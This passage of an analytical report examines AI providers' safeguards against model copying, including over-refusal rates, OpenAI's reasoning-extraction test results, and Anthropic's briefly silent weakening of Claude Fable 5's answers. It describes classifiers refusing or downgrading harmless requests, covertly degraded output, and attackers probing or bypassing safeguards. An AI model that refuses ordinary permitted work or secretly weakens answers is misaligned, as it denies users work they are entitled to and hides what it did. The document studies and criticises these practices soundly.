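| 0.1% as a share of | Honest requests blocked per million |
|---|---|
| all honest requests | about 1,000 |
| honest requests that reach the second stage (5%) | about 50 |
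| all blocked requests, if the service blocks 10,000 | 10 |

The first reading is the standard definition and the most likely one. Anthropic says the rate is below 0.1%, so the table gives upper limits.

Wrongly blocking a thousand requests in a million is a good result by the standards of the image-classifier defences. In the earlier example of Adaptive Misinformation, where 1% of queries were attacks, honest users received a tenth of the false answers at this rate. But if only one request in 10,000 were an attack and the filter still caught 90% of attacks, about 92% of blocked requests would come from honest customers.

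A program that needs 200 requests to finish a task would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. But wrongful blocks probably cluster among customers who ask for detailed reasoning, such as teachers and researchers.

Anthropic has published fuller figures for another safeguard. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports that its 2025 classifiers against harmful requests raised refusals in live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or up to 3,800 per million requests, and added 23.7% to the computation. The comparison doesn't show that the new filter is better, because the 2025 figure includes all additional refusals and the new filter's includes only mistaken ones. But the coverage of the October statement doesn't give the effect on real traffic or the extra computation, which customers could see in the older report.

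### OpenAI's 54% and 0.2%

OpenAI published its own test results on 20 November. When automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning a model had written for an earlier request, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. In a second test, which targeted the reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. Both tests pooled results from six attacking models.

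The first figure is a 270-fold reduction, but an attacker can choose the more effective of the two attacks, whose success rate fell 60-fold, from 54.0% to 0.9%. At that rate, a million attempts would still recover about 9,000 traces if OpenAI allowed them all, though its account bans are meant to prevent that. The test was internal, like Anthropic's, and an average over six attackers is weak evidence of how a more skilful attacker would do.

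OpenAI combined several measures, so the result doesn't show which of them made extraction harder. It trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning and used classifiers to check inputs and outputs. O'Shei adds that the classifiers scan the text a model sends to external tools before the customer's program receives it. Each measure could affect ordinary users, who might be refused an explanation or wait briefly at every tool call. IT之家 and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* report how much harder extraction has become, but neither reports a false-positive rate, a delay or any other drawback for users.

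This design can cause problems when a customer's program edits an earlier message. OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that came after that message and continues. Anthropic's API stops with an error by default, but developers can choose to have it drop reasoning blocks and report which ones. OpenAI's approach interrupts fewer programs, but a developer who doesn't notice the missing reasoning may see only that the model has become slower or less consistent, with no reason to suspect a defence against copying.

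## Claude Fable 5, weakened answers for flagged requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that made some answers worse without the user's knowledge. Researchers protested, and late the next day the company said it would make the safeguard visible. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use. The public version had extra restrictions on what it would help with.

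### Two safeguards that some reports merged

Anthropic said in its launch post that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer queries on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The user would see a notice each time this happened. A customer whose request looked like an attempt to copy Fable 5 therefore got a weaker model's answer.

The launch post left out a fourth category, which appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety information. This category covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the software that trains a model across many processors or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without the user knowing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, reproduces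 the original wording.

Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken answers to flagged requests. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see. Steering vectors shift the model's internal activations, as in the defence by Ngo and Chattopadhyay. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a service could switch on only for flagged requests.

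| Type of request | Who answered | Did the user know? | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 | yes | under 5% of sessions, including cybersecurity and biology |
| Frontier model development, at launch | Fable 5, weakened | no | about 0.03% of traffic |
| Frontier model development, after the change | Opus 4.8, or a refusal on the API | yes | none given |

Frontier development doesn't have to involve distillation. For example, someone could have Fable 5 repair a training pipeline and then train a model on data from other sources. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company was also concerned about speeding up developers with weaker safety measures.

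WinBuzzer (2026) nevertheless described the silent safeguard as a measure against distillation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 had silently switched to a less capable model. Both descriptions are wrong, but the episode still helps in judging defences against copying, because Anthropic used visible and silent degradation on the same model at the same time.

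### What 0.03% of traffic can mean for one customer

Anthropic expected the silent safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If 10,000 organisations sent 1,000 requests each, the safeguard would weaken 3,000 of the 10 million answers. If all 3,000 went to ten organisations, 30% of the answers those ten received would be weakened. If each of the ten sent ten times as many requests as the average customer, the share would be about 3%.

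If weakening an answer halves its value, the ten organisations in the first example lose 15% of the value of everything they ask for. The average loss across all customers is 0.015%, which no ordinary benchmark or survey could detect.

The other estimate, that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, doesn't cover these losses, because a fallback meant a switch to Opus 4.8 and the silent safeguard never switched models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch post's claim that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, but that can't have been true of sessions where the silent safeguard worked as intended.

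Neither estimate measures how many of the affected requests were innocent. Genuine attempts to build a frontier model are rare, so even an accurate classifier could flag mostly innocent requests, as in the Adaptive Misinformation example. The category is also hard to define, because safety research often involves training models and can look much like ordinary model development.

The original wording doesn't quantify how much worse the weakened answers would be. Anthropic expected little change except in frontier development, so a wrongly flagged user might have lost less than by switching to an older model. But the methods could also do broader damage, since early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company reports that the launched version didn't increase signs of distress in the model, but it tracked these out of concern for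 the model's welfare, and they don't show whether wrongly flagged users still got good answers.

### Losses for users whose answers were never weakened

Users outside the flagged group are also affected if they can't tell whether they belong to it, because they can't judge how likely it is that a wrong answer was weakened. Suppose Fable 5 normally gets 10% of a researcher's questions wrong, and 50% when the service weakens its answers. The chance that a wrong answer is a weakened one is then 0.15% for a customer who has 0.03% of answers weakened, and 68% for a customer who has 30% weakened.

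A researcher whose work is close to the boundary doesn't know which of these figures applies. If they consider both equally likely, they have to assign a 47% chance that any given wrong answer was weakened, even if the service has never weakened any of their answers. They can repeat the work with another model or check it by hand, which takes time, or stop using Fable 5.

Some researchers hesitated to use Fable 5. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that hardly any of the writer's friends in AI safety research could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use the model. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects that he couldn't trust Fable 5 in his own field. These are a few people's reactions from the first day or so, and they don't show how many people stopped using the model.

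The weakened answers also cost users money. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mentions researchers' concern that they had paid for output from a model that didn't do what they expected. Fable 5 charged $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. A user who received 100,000 tokens of weakened output would have paid $5, and probably spent more finding out what was wrong.

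### Why a visible safeguard has to block more

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defended its original choice on technical grounds. The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said that an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

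Probing can force a company to block more harmless requests. Suppose a classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100, and a plainly worded request for prohibited help scores at least 80. If the service announces every block, an attacker can keep rewording the request until it gets through. If rewording can lower the score by 20 points, the company has to lower its blocking threshold from 80 to 60, which also blocks many harmless requests. If the attacker never learns that the safeguard has acted, the company may be able to keep the threshold at 80.

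Some automated attacks depend on this kind of feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The method repeatedly changes a prompt based on whether the classifier flags it. Slightly worse code gives such a method much less information than a clear refusal does.

It is unclear how well silence would work against a skilled attacker. One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to recognise the weakened answers within hours, while another doubted that someone who had never seen Fable 5's full ability could easily do so. An attacker could also give several models the same tasks and look for any where Fable 5 did unexpectedly badly. The essay also argues that if silence resists attacks better, Anthropic had even more reason to use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons, yet it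 chose visible safeguards for both.

Choosing between the designs also requires more than comparing the number of false positives, because a silent safeguard could have fewer than a visible one and still do more harm. Users who see a notice can rephrase the request or use another model, but without one they may build on a poor answer for weeks.

### Errors nobody can report

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that complaints about unnecessary refusals helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. A silent safeguard removes this feedback and much of the pressure to act on it. The company could also extend the safeguard to more topics, and users would notice only that the model seemed worse.

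A visible error from the same week illustrates the difference. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a switch to Opus 4.8 on 10 June. Fable 5 answered it normally the next day. Opus 4.8 can explain protein well, so without the notice the journalist would probably have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

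Silent changes also distort evaluations. Suppose a university tests how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research by giving it 200 tasks in building training software. If the model would normally solve 120 but solves only 80 with the safeguard active, the researchers would report a success rate of 40% instead of 60%. They might conclude that the model is less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it is. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the safeguard would affect every run. Anthropic would know the cause, but outside researchers couldn't correct the result.

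### Apology and fallback to Opus 4.8

Critics objected to both the secrecy of the restriction and the restriction itself, and Anthropic's visible notice resolved only the first complaint. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Lambert, who found it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the restriction would increase Anthropic's lead because the company could keep using its best model for frontier research while limiting others. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

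Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", but it kept the restriction. It cited its terms of service and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, national security. The company didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries catch up in chips and the software that runs on them.

What happens to a flagged request now depends on how the customer uses Claude. In Anthropic's web, desktop and phone applications, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically and the user sees a notice. On the main API, the service by default blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can have their program retry with another model or turn on automatic fallback. A program that does neither gets no answer, which is more inconvenient than a weaker answer but much easier to diagnose.

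Anthropic told Goldman that users "may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers. According to the revised system card, the company put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon had a request moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. The commenter thought the answer was good and wouldn't have noticed the switch without being notified.

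Other users know that Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on their flagged requests, so they can estimate their loss from published benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Anthropic reports scores of 80 for Fable 5 and 69.2 for Opus 4.8. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, the scores are 29.3 and 13.4. Someone with difficult programming work could lose more than half the successful answers on flagged requests.

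The system card also compares benchmark scores for Fable 5, the public version, and the less restricted Mythos 5. Their scores differed by 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro and 3.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 on Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 84.3 and Opus 4.8 82.7, so Fable 5 lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Some of that loss could be variation between runs, but Anthropic attributes lower scores on certain benchmarks to the safeguards.

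### Later changes in the number of false alarms

False alarms in cybersecurity increased before they fell. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

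According to the blog Rentier Digital, a benchmark project called BridgeMind found in a 12-task test that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Nine of the tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind scored each as zero. With nine zeros, a plain average could be at most 25, so the score must include something else. The result therefore measures how often the service intervened, not how well customers' debugging went. Readers could find this out because the switches were visible. If the service had weakened answers silently, the same test would have suggested that Fable 5 had become much worse at debugging.

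Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should see far fewer interruptions. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still got a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

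The 85% drop counts all fallbacks, including those Anthropic wants to keep. Suppose 10 of 100 biology fallbacks at launch were justified, and the new classifier still catches all 10. An 85% drop leaves 15 fallbacks, 5 of which are false alarms. False alarms have then fallen from 90 to 5, or about 94%, but they still make up a third of the remaining fallbacks. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't report how often it misses such research.

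Anthropic could have counted its interventions when they were silent, but making them visible lets other people count them too, by sending the same questions before and after an update and recording the notices. Users can also report mistaken interventions. Anthropic asks users to keep sending feedback in its August announcement, but the announcement doesn't establish how much such reports contributed to the improvement.

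Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the next version of the model. The company gave a false-positive rate for its distillation safeguards in October, but these updates don't include one for the frontier-development classifier that replaced the silent safeguard.
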